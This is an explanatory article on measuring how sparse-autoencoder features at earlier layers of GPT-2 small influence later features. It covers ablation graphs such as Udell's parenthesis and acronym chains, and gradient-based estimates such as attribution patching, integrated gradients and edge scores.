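# Measuring how earlier features influence later features in GPT-2 small

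## GPT-2 small, its features, and what it means for one feature to influence another

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, the fewest of any GPT-2 model, and it learned by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, according to its Hugging Face model card. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, have studied this model for years. Much of their work now starts from features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that are active on few tokens and often have a meaning a person can recognise, such as "this word is inside brackets". With a list of features for every layer, researchers can then ask which features at one layer cause which features at a later one. To answer that, they need to know how the model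 is built and define "cause" carefully.

### The model

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. At every token position it keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector twice: once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer. Write xₖ for the stream as it enters layer k, counting from 0. Then, following the account in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

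x′ₖ = xₖ + Attnₖ(xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = x′ₖ + MLPₖ(x′ₖ)

The stream at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its output. Because both operations are linear and the stream does no processing of its own, one can multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a much later one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the results virtual weights. They measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Layer normalisation makes this measure slightly inexact because its scaling factor changes with the input.

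Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·W·xⱼ to the stream at position i, where W is a fixed matrix for that head and Aᵢⱼ is the weight on position j. The head computes A for each text from how well the vectors at the two positions match. An MLP applies the same function to each position separately. A feature at one token can therefore affect a feature at another token only through at least one attention head, and only if the other token comes later in the text, because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones.

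GPT-2 small is old and weak, but it became the usual test bed partly because Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which gave researchers a known answer to check new methods against. The model also needs little computing power. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, recorded its activity on 300 prompts in about ten minutes on a laptop. Its wide use has also led people to build more tools for it, so *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a paper on new ways of extracting features, still includes it among its comparisons. These advantages don't make GPT-2 small representative of other models, and Barez and colleagues warn that even a complete understanding of one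 model may fail to carry over to others.

### Sparse autoencoders and Bloom's dictionaries

The individual neurons of a language model make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better units. It is a small network, trained separately from the model, that takes in an activity vector x and rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

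f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

x = x̂ + ε

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of f is zero or positive. Entry fᵢ is the activation of feature i, column i of the decoder matrix D is that feature's direction, and b and c are constant offsets. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty makes most activations zero on any given token, but a known side effect is that it also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present.

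The SAE error, ε, is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the original model, the remaining layers use all of x, including ε. Replacing x with x̂ before running those layers gives a slightly different model, and a later feature may depend on something in ε that no earlier feature describes.

Most feature-level work on GPT-2 small uses one set of dictionaries, released in February 2024 in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). Bloom trained 12 SAEs on 300 million tokens of web text, one for the residual stream at the input of each layer, with 32 × 768 = 24,576 features each. "Layer 0" in this set therefore means the embeddings before any layer has acted, and no dictionary covers the output of the last layer. The selected figures from Bloom show that reconstruction gets harder with depth. The last column is the model's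 next-token prediction loss when the reconstruction x̂ replaces x at that one layer (lower is better).

| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |
| Unmodified model | – | – | 3.3 |

Readers of the release argued about that last column. One pointed out that a rise of 0.3 is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters (on different text, so the comparison is loose), and that the errors might add up if all 12 SAEs were inserted at once. Another tried to reproduce the losses and got much worse ones. Bloom checked again and stood by the figures, and a further replication came out closer to Bloom's. Differences in how people handled padding and tokenisation may explain the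 disagreement, but nobody in the thread settled the question. The dictionaries still became standard, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call them the "de-facto reference release". Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts them with short descriptions written by a language model, which are not always right. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature whose label describes a country or region but which fires on the letters "ria".

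Twelve dictionaries of 24,576 features each hold about 295,000 features in total. There are 11 × 24,576² pairs of features in adjacent layers, which is more than 6 billion, and about 40 billion pairs if any earlier layer can be paired with any later one. These counts don't include the different token positions at which the two features can occur. There are too many pairs to test each one by experiment. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for seeking an alternative to interventions when the units are SAE features.

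### Firing together, causing, and being read

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained their own SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP layers. Each SAE has as many features as each of Bloom's. Two of these features serve as an example. The MLP of layer 0 writes an "open bracket" feature at a "[", and the attention output of layer 1 has an "inside square brackets" feature that is active on the following tokens until the bracket closes.

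The claim might be only that the two features co-fire, meaning that text that activates one tends to activate the other. Testing this requires no experiment, only a large body of text and a way to score how often the features coincide. Co-firing is weak evidence of influence, because both features can respond to the same word by separate routes without either influencing the other. A low co-firing score is also weak evidence against influence. The open-bracket feature fires at the bracket and the other feature fires on later tokens, so a score that compares activations at the same position could miss most of the connection.

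A stronger claim is that changing the open-bracket feature changes the inside-brackets feature. To test this, a researcher ablates the open-bracket feature by setting its activation to zero or another fixed value, leaving the rest of the activity, including the SAE error, unchanged. The researcher then runs the remaining layers and measures the inside-brackets feature. If its activation falls, the open-bracket feature influences it on that text, directly or indirectly.

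Moghadasi and Ghaderi show how much these two claims can differ, though their outcome is the model's answer and not a second feature. On their 300 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, feature 17,491 of Bloom's layer-8 dictionary was on average about 56 times more active when the model failed than when it succeeded. The feature's label mentions cryptographic keys, but it fired on sentences in which someone hands over "the keys", and the model got 42 of those 45 sentences wrong. Zeroing the feature didn't help, as it might have if the model were failing because it confused the two senses of "keys". Accuracy on the 45 sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The word "keys" apparently causes both the feature's activity and the errors. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that the experiment leaves open whether several features cause the errors together, or whether the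 errors arise in an earlier layer.

The most demanding claim identifies the mechanism, meaning the path through which the earlier feature affects the later one. Ge and colleagues argued for such a path between the open-bracket and inside-brackets features. For the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", they used the model's weights and attention pattern to compute how much of the inside-brackets activation came from the open-bracket feature. The share was 104.1% at a "1", 102.6% at the "2" and 314.2% at the "3". A share above 100% means that other contributions are negative. The main negative contribution comes from a "close bracket" feature, which explains why the share is so large after the inner bracket has closed. On average, 83.8% of the open-bracket contribution passed through head 1 in layer 1, which also carried the suppression from closing brackets. This head attends to brackets almost regardless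 of the current token. Knowing the path supports predictions that a causal effect alone does not, such as that disabling this head should remove most of the connection. The calculation takes the attention pattern as given, so explaining why the head attends to brackets required a separate analysis.

### Total and direct effect

An upstream feature can affect a downstream one by several routes at once, so the size of the effect depends on which routes are counted. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) sets out the standard definitions from causal inference. The total effect is the change in the outcome when we set the cause to a new value and let everything in between respond. The direct effect is the change when we instead hold everything in between fixed.

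An upstream feature A can affect a downstream feature B both directly and through a feature M between them. Suppose M = 0.5A and B = 0.5A + 1.5M. When A is 4, M is 2 and B is 5. If we set A to zero and let M change with it, B drops to 0, so the total effect is 5. If we set A to zero but hold M at 2, B drops only to 3, so the direct effect is 2. The remaining 3 is the indirect effect through M. The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too. The pill's total effect could be close to zero even though its direct effect is harmful.

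In a linear system like this one, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, and the direct effect is the same whatever level M is held at. Features have thresholds, though, and a threshold is enough to break both properties. Let B = ReLU(0.5A + 1.5M − 3). With A at 4 and M at 2, B is 2. Zeroing A and letting M follow takes B to 0, so the total effect is 2. Zeroing A while holding M at 2 also takes B to 0, as does zeroing M while leaving A at 4. Each route seems to account for the whole effect, because B needs both inputs to pass its threshold here. If A and M both start at zero, however, raising A to 4 while holding M at zero leaves B at 0, so the direct effect is 0. Pearl distinguishes the "controlled" direct effect, where the experimenter picks the level for M, from the "natural" one, where M keeps the value it had before the change. A reported direct effect between features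 is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used and what the starting point was.

Whether an effect is direct also depends on what counts as an intermediate step. Wang and colleagues separated direct from indirect effects with a technique they named path patching, in which they replaced the output of one head with its output on a different sentence, but only along chosen routes. Their "direct" routes could pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads. If the units are features, the same route might contain several intermediate steps. They also found that some heads, which they called backup name movers, copy the right name only when the heads that usually do so are knocked out. When a model compensates in this way, the measured total effect of a component is small even though the model normally relies on it.

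### On one prompt, or on all inputs

Barez and colleagues divide research on circuits, the subgraphs of a model that produce some behaviour, into work that explains the model's answer to a single query and work that explains a capability across a dataset. Claims about connections between features divide in the same way. A claim might be that the open bracket at the third token of one prompt raised the inside-brackets feature at the fourth by a certain amount, or that open-bracket features raise inside-brackets features in general, across all inputs.

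The weights are one place to look for the general statement, because they are the same for every input. In the bracket example, the upstream feature at position j contributes to the downstream feature at position i through the head. This contribution is the product of the upstream activation, the attention Aᵢⱼ, and a number that depends only on the weights. If that number is large, the contribution would be large when the upstream feature fires and the head attends to it, but whether either happens depends on the text.

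The other option is to average the measured effects, but for rare features the result depends heavily on which tokens are included. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand and raises another feature's activation by 5 each time, its average effect is 5 over the tokens where it is active and 0.005 over all tokens.

A comparison by Ge and colleagues shows how badly a single prompt can mislead. They analysed the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with the first two names swapped. The answer is "Mary" in both, and earlier work had treated the two forms as interchangeable. The same attention heads appeared in both circuits, but the features were completely different. When Mary was named second, the model picked her out as the name that follows "and". When she was named first, it relied on a feature for the person the text is mainly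 about. Ge and colleagues accept that their circuits are specific to certain inputs and might not generalise.

### What the residual stream carries forward

Another complication is that whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Each of Bloom's 12 dictionaries describes the whole stream at its layer, so one persisting direction can appear as a different feature in successive dictionaries. Balcells and colleagues found six features about the word "panic", one in each of layers 0 to 5, each correlated at 0.96 or more with the next. Most likely the early part of the model wrote this direction once and later layers left it in place.

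Ablation will report a strong connection between such neighbours. To see where it comes from, let dᵢ be the direction of feature i at layer k and eⱼ the encoder row of feature j at layer k+1. Removing feature i changes the input to feature j's ReLU by

−fᵢ (eⱼ·dᵢ) + eⱼ·(change in Attnₖ + change in MLPₖ)

The first term reflects only persistence, because removing the earlier feature takes its direction out of the stream. Only the second term involves what layer k computed. For the panic features, the first term presumably accounts for nearly all of the effect. The effect is still causal, since the later feature would stop activating without the earlier one, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises panic.

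Balcells and colleagues counted features in adjacent layers as counterparts only if their correlation was at least 0.95. By that measure, more than half of the features at each layer have no counterpart in the next, rising to 80% in the later layers. A missing counterpart could mean that the direction is gone from the residual stream, or that it is still there and the next layer's SAE failed to capture it. They looked for the missing directions in that SAE's error and found no sign of them, which suggests that these features do end, perhaps by splitting or merging.

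Dictionaries of the full stream also hide long-range direct effects. The features and the error at layer 3, taken over all positions, add up to the entire stream at that layer, and every later layer depends only on that stream. If we hold them fixed, no change at layer 2 can reach layer 6. This definition therefore counts every connection that spans more than one layer as indirect, even when layer 6 reads exactly what layer 2 wrote. Ge and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting dictionaries to what each attention or MLP layer adds to the stream. A feature in one of these dictionaries is active when its layer writes it, and any later layer can read it directly.

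## Switching off one feature and watching the next layer (2023–2024)

The most direct way to learn how an earlier feature affects later ones is to switch it off and see how they change. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this for one feature in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, to demonstrate a use for a feature dictionary. They used Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, so their result is not evidence about GPT-2 small, but the method carried over.

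They chose a target feature in the last layer that is active on text inside parentheses and promotes a closing parenthesis as the next token. They sampled 20 passages on which its activation was at least half the maximum it reached in their data. Then they ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn, reran the model on those passages, and ranked the features by how far the target's activation fell. Features high in the ranking could become the next targets, and so on down the layers. This produces a tree with the closing-parenthesis feature at its root and the features that support it as branches.

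The tree has no control, so a reader can't tell how large an effect switching off an arbitrary feature would have had. Ranking features by how far the target falls also favours those that support the target over those that suppress it, and Ge and colleagues later found that suppressing features matter a good deal for brackets. Cunningham and colleagues noted that many features in different layers had similar meanings and often pointed in similar directions. Some branches may therefore show only that a direction stayed in the residual stream.

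### Udell's procedure

That tree led Udell (2024) to ask, in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, whether a model's handling of ordinary text is generally this readable. Udell fixed a prompt and tested every feature in Bloom's 12 dictionaries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had worked backwards from one chosen feature.

1. Choose a prompt and one token position in it. In the published examples this is the last position, where the model predicts how the text continues.
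2. Take one feature i in the dictionary of layer k, and run the model with that feature's activation set to zero.
3. Record the change in every feature of the dictionary at layer k+1, compared with a normal run.
4. Repeat for the other features and layers.
5. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, keep a fixed number of the largest changes, whatever their sign. These are the edges. Discard any edge that doesn't join another to form a path of at least two.

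The second step needs some care because the dictionaries are imperfect. Udell's code encodes the stream x and decodes it twice, once normally to get x̂ and once with feature i at zero to get x̂₋ᵢ. It then adds only the difference to the original stream:

x′ = x + (x̂₋ᵢ − x̂) = x − fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction. Neither reconstruction includes the SAE error ε, so their difference doesn't either, and x′ keeps ε unchanged. If Udell had replaced x with x̂₋ᵢ, every measured effect would have mixed the removal of one feature with the loss of everything the dictionary fails to capture. For most single features, the lost error would probably have been larger than the removed feature.

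An edge's weight is the downstream feature's activation with feature i switched off, minus its activation in the normal run. A negative weight means feature i was supporting the downstream feature, and a positive weight means feature i was suppressing it. Unlike the tree, these graphs can show suppression. Each edge combines the change's persistence in the residual stream with layer k's response to it. Influence across several layers appears only as a chain of one-layer steps.

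### The cost of testing every feature

Running the model once with one feature switched off shows how all 24,576 features in the next layer change. For a single prompt, measuring the more than 6 billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers therefore takes 11 × 24,576 = 270,336 runs, plus one normal run for comparison.

Most of those runs change nothing, because a feature that is off throughout the prompt has fᵢ = 0, so subtracting fᵢdᵢ leaves the stream as it was. According to Bloom's figures, about 12 to 71 features are active on a typical token, depending on the layer, so perhaps one or two thousand runs could change anything on a three-token prompt. Skipping the rest makes a short prompt quick to process, but the saving shrinks as prompts get longer, and the whole search must be repeated for each new text. A claim about how two features interact in general would need thousands of prompts.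 Udell acknowledged the problem and pointed to a gradient method, published during the project, that approximates the same graphs. The number of passes it needs doesn't grow with the size of the dictionary.

### Four chains after "Copyright (C"

Udell's worked example is the prompt "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 small splits into three tokens. The model assigns 82.3% probability to ")" as the next token. The next most likely is "VS" at 0.9%, followed by other capital letters that would extend an abbreviation.

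The procedure produced four separate graphs at the last position. Udell interpreted the features in one graph as being about text inside parentheses, those in two others as being about words beginning with C, and those in the fourth as being about acronyms. Each graph is roughly a chain in which a feature at one layer supports a feature of similar meaning at the next. The longest chain spans almost the whole model.

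The chains show one sign of interaction. One of the C-word chains strongly supports features 667 and 8,100 in the layer-11 dictionary, and the acronym chain strongly suppresses both. That would make sense if the model is comparing "C" as the start of a word with "C" as part of an abbreviation, but the graph isn't enough to establish this.

None of the four chains extends back to layer 0, the token embeddings. Udell suspected that attention heads write these directions, so the embedding at the last position contributes little to them. This must be at least partly right for the parenthesis chain, because the token "C" carries no information about a bracket before it. It is less convincing for the C-word chains, where the relevant letter is the current token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers another possible reason. It compares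 the directions in Bloom's dictionaries and reports that 86.8% of layer-0 features have no match in layer 1 with a cosine similarity above 0.3, compared with 16.0% from layer 1 to layer 2. If one embedding feature spreads its effect over many layer-1 features, no single edge may be large enough to pass the cutoff.

### Testing the chains on new prompts

A label such as "acronyms" is only a person's interpretation of some features, so Udell tested each chain on a new prompt that suited its label. He ablated all the features in the chain together and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. As a control, he ablated the same number of features in the same layers, using feature number 0 in each layer. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

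| Chain | Layers ablated | End of the new prompt | Top token, before | Chain off | Control off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 3–7 | "begins with ( and ends with" | ")" 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words, first | 3–9 | "a new report from C" | "NET" 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second | 1–10 | "a new report from C" | "NET" 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | 4–10 | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

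The chain accounts for all of the probability on ")" and all of the 14.9% on a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop, where the control removed only 2.3 points. The probability of an opening parenthesis rose by 32.6 points from 1.7%. The sentence is about brackets in Lisp, and after the ablation the model still predicted a bracket, but an opening one. This fits a chain that records being inside an open parenthesis better than one that records brackets as a topic.

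The acronym result is nearly as good. With the chain off, "irms", which would make "Firms", gained the most (19.4 points), and other pieces that turn "F" into the beginning of a word gained less. With the control off, "DI" barely changed.

The two C-word tests show little, because ablating an arbitrary set of features reduced "NET" as much as ablating the chain did. The other tokens give a hint in favour of the first chain. Ablating it removed all 10.4 points from "iti" (as in "Citi"), while ablating its control removed 1.9. With the chain ablated, the full stop gained most, rising 29.2 points, as though "C" were already a complete name. With the control ablated, the tokens that gained most were other continuations of "C". There is no such hint for the second chain. Ablating it raised several C-words, including "Crain", and ablating its control reduced "iti" more than ablating the chain did.

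Measuring changes in probability can hide differences between ablations. A token that starts at 14.9% can't lose more than 14.9 points, so two ablations that both reduce it to zero look identical even if one had a much stronger effect. Logits, the model's raw scores for each token, have no such floor and might have separated the C-word chains from their controls.

The controls are also weak, because Udell chose feature 0 by its index, not for any resemblance to the features in the chain. Zeroing an inactive feature has no effect, so a small change under the control might mean only that the control features were mostly off. At least one of them must have been on for the "report from C" prompt, because zeroing them moved "NET". On the acronym prompt, where the control did almost nothing, a fairer comparison would have used features as active as those in the chain. Each test also has only one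 control set, so the results don't show how unusual a drop of 42.2 or 80.7 points would be among many such sets. Better controls probably wouldn't erase differences this large, but each difference was measured on only one prompt.

Later work has made such controls stricter. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares each ablated set with other sets of the same size, whose features fire about as often and as strongly, and reports the spread across them. Cho and colleagues applied the same subtraction, x − fᵢdᵢ, to 220 features at one layer of GPT-2 small, using Bloom's dictionaries. Each feature's direction was close to the embedding of a single token. For comparison, they drew other features from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two. Over 4,096 passages of web text, ablating the single-token features lowered the logit of their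 token significantly more than ablating the matched features (p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸⁰). It also changed what can be read from the stream at every later layer. This is good evidence that removing one feature can have a specific effect that lasts through the model. However, the experiment covers an easy class of features and measures the effect on a token's logit rather than on a second feature.

### Partial ablation, isolation and unrelated text

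The effect of setting a feature to zero might not predict the effects of smaller changes. Udell checked this on one edge, from feature 953 in layer 3 to feature 7,780 in layer 4, by multiplying the upstream activation by a range of factors. The downstream response was almost linear, with a single discontinuity, so full ablation predicts the effect of partial ablation fairly well on this edge.

The straight line may also indicate what kind of edge this is. If the edge reflects only persistence, the earlier feature's contribution to the downstream feature's input, fᵢ(eⱼ·dᵢ), is exactly proportional to fᵢ, and the line bends only where the downstream feature crosses its threshold. A contribution that passed through the MLP would more likely curve. Linearity doesn't prove persistence, though, because an MLP can also respond almost linearly over some range.

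Udell's other checks were less successful. His tests on new prompts measured whether a chain is necessary for a prediction. To test whether it is sufficient, he kept the chain and ablated every other feature, and the model's output became nonsense. He concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, in which a chain works as a self-contained circuit, must be false. The failure is hard to interpret beyond that, because removing everything else leaves a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training. Replacing the other features with less disruptive values than zero might have given a different result.

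He also ablated the chains on hundreds of short snippets of web text unrelated to their labels. Ideally, this would not have changed the output. Averaged over the snippets, the effects looked like noise, with no pattern that matched the labels, but they were not zero. One reader suggested that features interfere with one another because their directions are only approximately orthogonal, so almost everything depends slightly on almost everything else. Under the subtraction formula, ablating a feature changes nothing where the feature is off, so some of the chain's features must have been active on text that their labels don't describe.

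A small audit of Bloom's layer-8 dictionary supports the same conclusion. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) matched features to 83 hand-written concepts and found seven whose directions fitted well enough to test. Bal then compared how much ablating each feature suppressed its own concept's tokens with how much it moved those of the other concepts. The median ratio was 1.63 (95% interval 0.05 to 5.34), where 1 means no difference. Seven features are too few to settle much, but the result gives no reason to expect that ablating a feature affects only its own concept.

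In July 2025 Udell added that the original check had been too small and that validation results "do clean up at scale", meaning when ablations are run over a substantial part of a dataset. He gave no figures. His remark makes the noise on unrelated text less worrying, but it isn't relevant to the failed sufficiency test.

### Does a chain explain a computation?

Udell interprets the residual stream as the model's "working memory". In this picture, each layer is like a software module that reads from and writes to a shared scratchpad, which holds the current guesses about the next token. A chain shows one of these guesses persisting from layer to layer. It begins where a layer writes the guess and ends where a layer erases it.

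The parenthesis and acronym tests support the claim about content. Information that one can label "inside parentheses" is present over several layers, and the prediction depends on it. But Cho and colleagues found that 60–70% of features persist from one layer to the next after the early layers, judging by their directions. Many edges in these chains may therefore show only that the information was still there, like those between the "panic" features.

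The tests on new prompts don't check the links either, because Udell ablated every feature in a chain at once. The results show that the features matter for the output as a group, but they would have been the same if five features had each affected the prediction without influencing one another. Testing the links would require ablating only the first feature and checking whether the last one's activation falls.

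The beginning of a chain may be more interesting, because something must have written the information there. But a chain can also begin at a particular layer because an earlier edge just missed the cutoff, or because the previous dictionary has no single feature for the same direction. Ge and colleagues found their "inside square brackets" feature in the attention output of layer 1, while Udell's parenthesis chain starts at layer 3. These results don't contradict each other, because they involve different dictionaries and different kinds of bracket, but they are a reason not to assume that layer 2 detected that the text was inside parentheses.

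Udell's graphs also leave out the attention that carries information about the "(" to the position of the "C", which is the step that would explain most about this example. The code removes a feature at every position at once, so an edge measured at the "C" could reflect a change at the "C" itself or at the bracket before it. The graph doesn't show which, and it doesn't identify any attention head. Udell accepted that the chains give the "what" and the "where" of the model's processing, and that the "how" requires studying the layer that wrote the information. A first step would be to subtract the persistence term, fᵢ(eⱼ·dᵢ), for each edge before applying the downstream threshold, and see how much of the effect remains.

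## Estimating all connections at once with gradients, and a failed test on GPT-2 small (2024–2025)

Udell's ablation graphs needed a separate run of the model for every upstream feature. Gradients can replace most of those runs with an estimate. A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. The backward pass, a standard step in training a network, computes the gradient of one chosen number with respect to every internal quantity of the model at once. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* used these gradients to find the parts of a model that matter for an output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to SAE features and the edges between them. Udell and colleagues then tried to use the extended method to explain GPT-2 small's ordinary predictions step by step, and reported in July 2025 that they had failed.

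### Replacing an ablation with a slope

Let m be a number that depends on the model's output, such as the prediction loss or the difference between two tokens' logits. A feature has activation a in the normal run, and an ablation sets it to a′. The true effect of the ablation is m(a′) − m(a), which takes another run to measure. Attribution patching estimates it as

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

with the slope taken from the normal run. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it treats m as a straight line in a. If a feature has activation 4 and slope 0.05, the estimated effect of zeroing it is −4 × 0.05 = −0.2.

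Nanda designed the method for pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as which of two names appears a second time, so a′ is the activation on the other prompt. The method estimates the effect of every component at every position from one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each component at each position. Nanda calculated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family.

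If m is the activation of a downstream feature, a single backward pass estimates the total effect of every earlier feature on it. An ablation run instead shows the effect of one upstream feature on everything downstream, so listing all connections between active features would take about as many backward passes as ablation runs. Researchers can use much less computation by first running a backward pass from the output to find which features matter for the prediction, then computing connections only for those features.

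### Where the straight line fails

Nanda checked the estimates against exact patching on GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. They were good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poor for the whole residual stream and the output of the first MLP. Marks and colleagues found a similar pattern for SAE features in Pythia-70M, using 30 inputs. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors but underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

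Layer normalisation is part of the reason. It rescales the residual stream to a fixed size before a layer reads it. Adding a little more of what the stream already contains changes its length but not its direction, so the rescaling cancels the change and the slope is zero. Nanda worked this out to explain the poor results for the residual stream. If a large part of the stream is removed, however, the rescaling scales up whatever remains to the usual size, and the next layer may receive a very different vector. A slope measured before the removal does not capture this effect.

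The size of the step probably also explains much of the trouble with the first MLP. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, an average of 5 features were active per token in the first MLP, compared with 69 to 160 in the later ones, so zeroing one feature removes a large share of the first MLP's output. Nanda suspected another cause in GPT-2 small, where the first MLP seems to act as a second embedding that later layers use in place of the token itself. Tokens are discrete, so the slope at one token may be a poor guide to what happens at another. Neither cause explains the trouble in the early residual stream of Pythia-70M, whose dictionaries have about as many active features as the later ones. The likelier cause there is the number of layers that follow, each of which can add some nonlinearity.

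Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced missed effects to two other causes. The first is saturation. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a slight change to its inputs does almost nothing, so the slope is close to zero even when a large change would redirect the head's attention. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the model. The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If these are +1.0 and −0.9, the total is 0.1, and an error of about a tenth in the indirect estimate can bring the estimated total close to zero. To fix this, they repeated the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the results.

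They also recommended using the estimates only to decide what to test first, by patching the components in order from the largest estimated effect to the smallest. This rules out components that only seemed important, but it can't recover one whose estimate was wrongly near zero. They therefore also patched random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what the method had missed. Nanda had likewise presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) calls the method fast but unfaithful to the full model, and uses it as a first filter before a slower method.

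### Ten slopes instead of one

Marks and colleagues used a more accurate estimate, integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between a and a′:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/N) Σ ∂m/∂a, with the slope taken at αa + (1 − α)a′

They used N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For an ablation to zero, they therefore measured the slope with the feature at 0%, 10%, and so on up to 90% of its normal activation. If the curve is flat at the normal value and steep at lower values, some of the ten points fall on the steep part. The formula in the 2024 preprint omits the factor 1/N, which would make every effect ten times too large. The conference version by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) corrects this.

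The method needs more passes because changing one feature also changes the features that depend on it, so it has to process the dictionaries one at a time. With three dictionaries per layer, GPT-2 small would have 36, and ten steps for each would take 360 forward and backward passes. For a prompt of a few tokens, ablating every active feature would take only a few times as much compute. The difference is much larger for a long prompt, because the number of passes this method needs doesn't grow with the number of tokens.

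*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a correction that needs less computation. It keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules, treating the scaling factor in layer normalisation, the attention weights and part of each MLP's activation function as constants. On 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts, its estimates tracked exact patching better than attribution patching did in all eight models tested, including GPT-2 small. The largest improvement was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. On feature circuits in Pythia-70M, the method did about as well as integrated gradients. Because it holds attention weights constant, it misses any influence that works by changing where a head attends.

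### The score of an edge

The estimates described so far rank features by their effect on the output. Researchers had already adapted them to connections between larger components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) scored every edge in a model's computation graph with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) added integrated gradients to find circuits that better preserve the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues needed to score edges between features.

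Take an upstream feature u, a downstream feature d and an output number m. If an ablation changes u by Δu, then d changes by about (∂d/∂u)·Δu, and that moves m by about (∂m/∂d)·(∂d/∂u)·Δu. The slope ∂d/∂u from an ordinary backward pass covers every route from u to d, including those through other features and SAE errors between them. The graph already has separate edges for those routes, so counting them here would count them twice. For each intermediate node n, the contribution to the slope is (∂d/∂n)·(∂n/∂u), and Marks and colleagues subtracted it:

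edge(u→d) = ∂m/∂d · [∂d/∂u − Σₙ (∂d/∂n)·(∂n/∂u)] · Δu

Suppose m is the prediction loss and u has activation 2, which the ablation sets to 0, so Δu = −2. The total slope of d with respect to u is 0.5, of which 0.2 runs through one intermediate node. That leaves a direct slope of 0.3. The slope of the loss with respect to d is −0.3, meaning that d helps the prediction. The edge is then

−0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) × (−2) = 0.18

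Zeroing u lowers d by 0.6 along the direct route, which raises the loss by 0.18. Without the subtraction, the score would be 0.30, and the extra 0.12 comes from the route through the intermediate node.

The score is narrower than an ablation graph because it estimates only how much u affects the output through d. In this example, the effect of u on d alone is −0.6, before multiplying by ∂m/∂d. If d had no influence on the loss, the edge would be zero however strongly u controlled d. The score also depends on d being active in the normal run. If u suppresses d completely, d is below its threshold, where the slope is zero, so the method gives no edge even though ablating u might switch d on.

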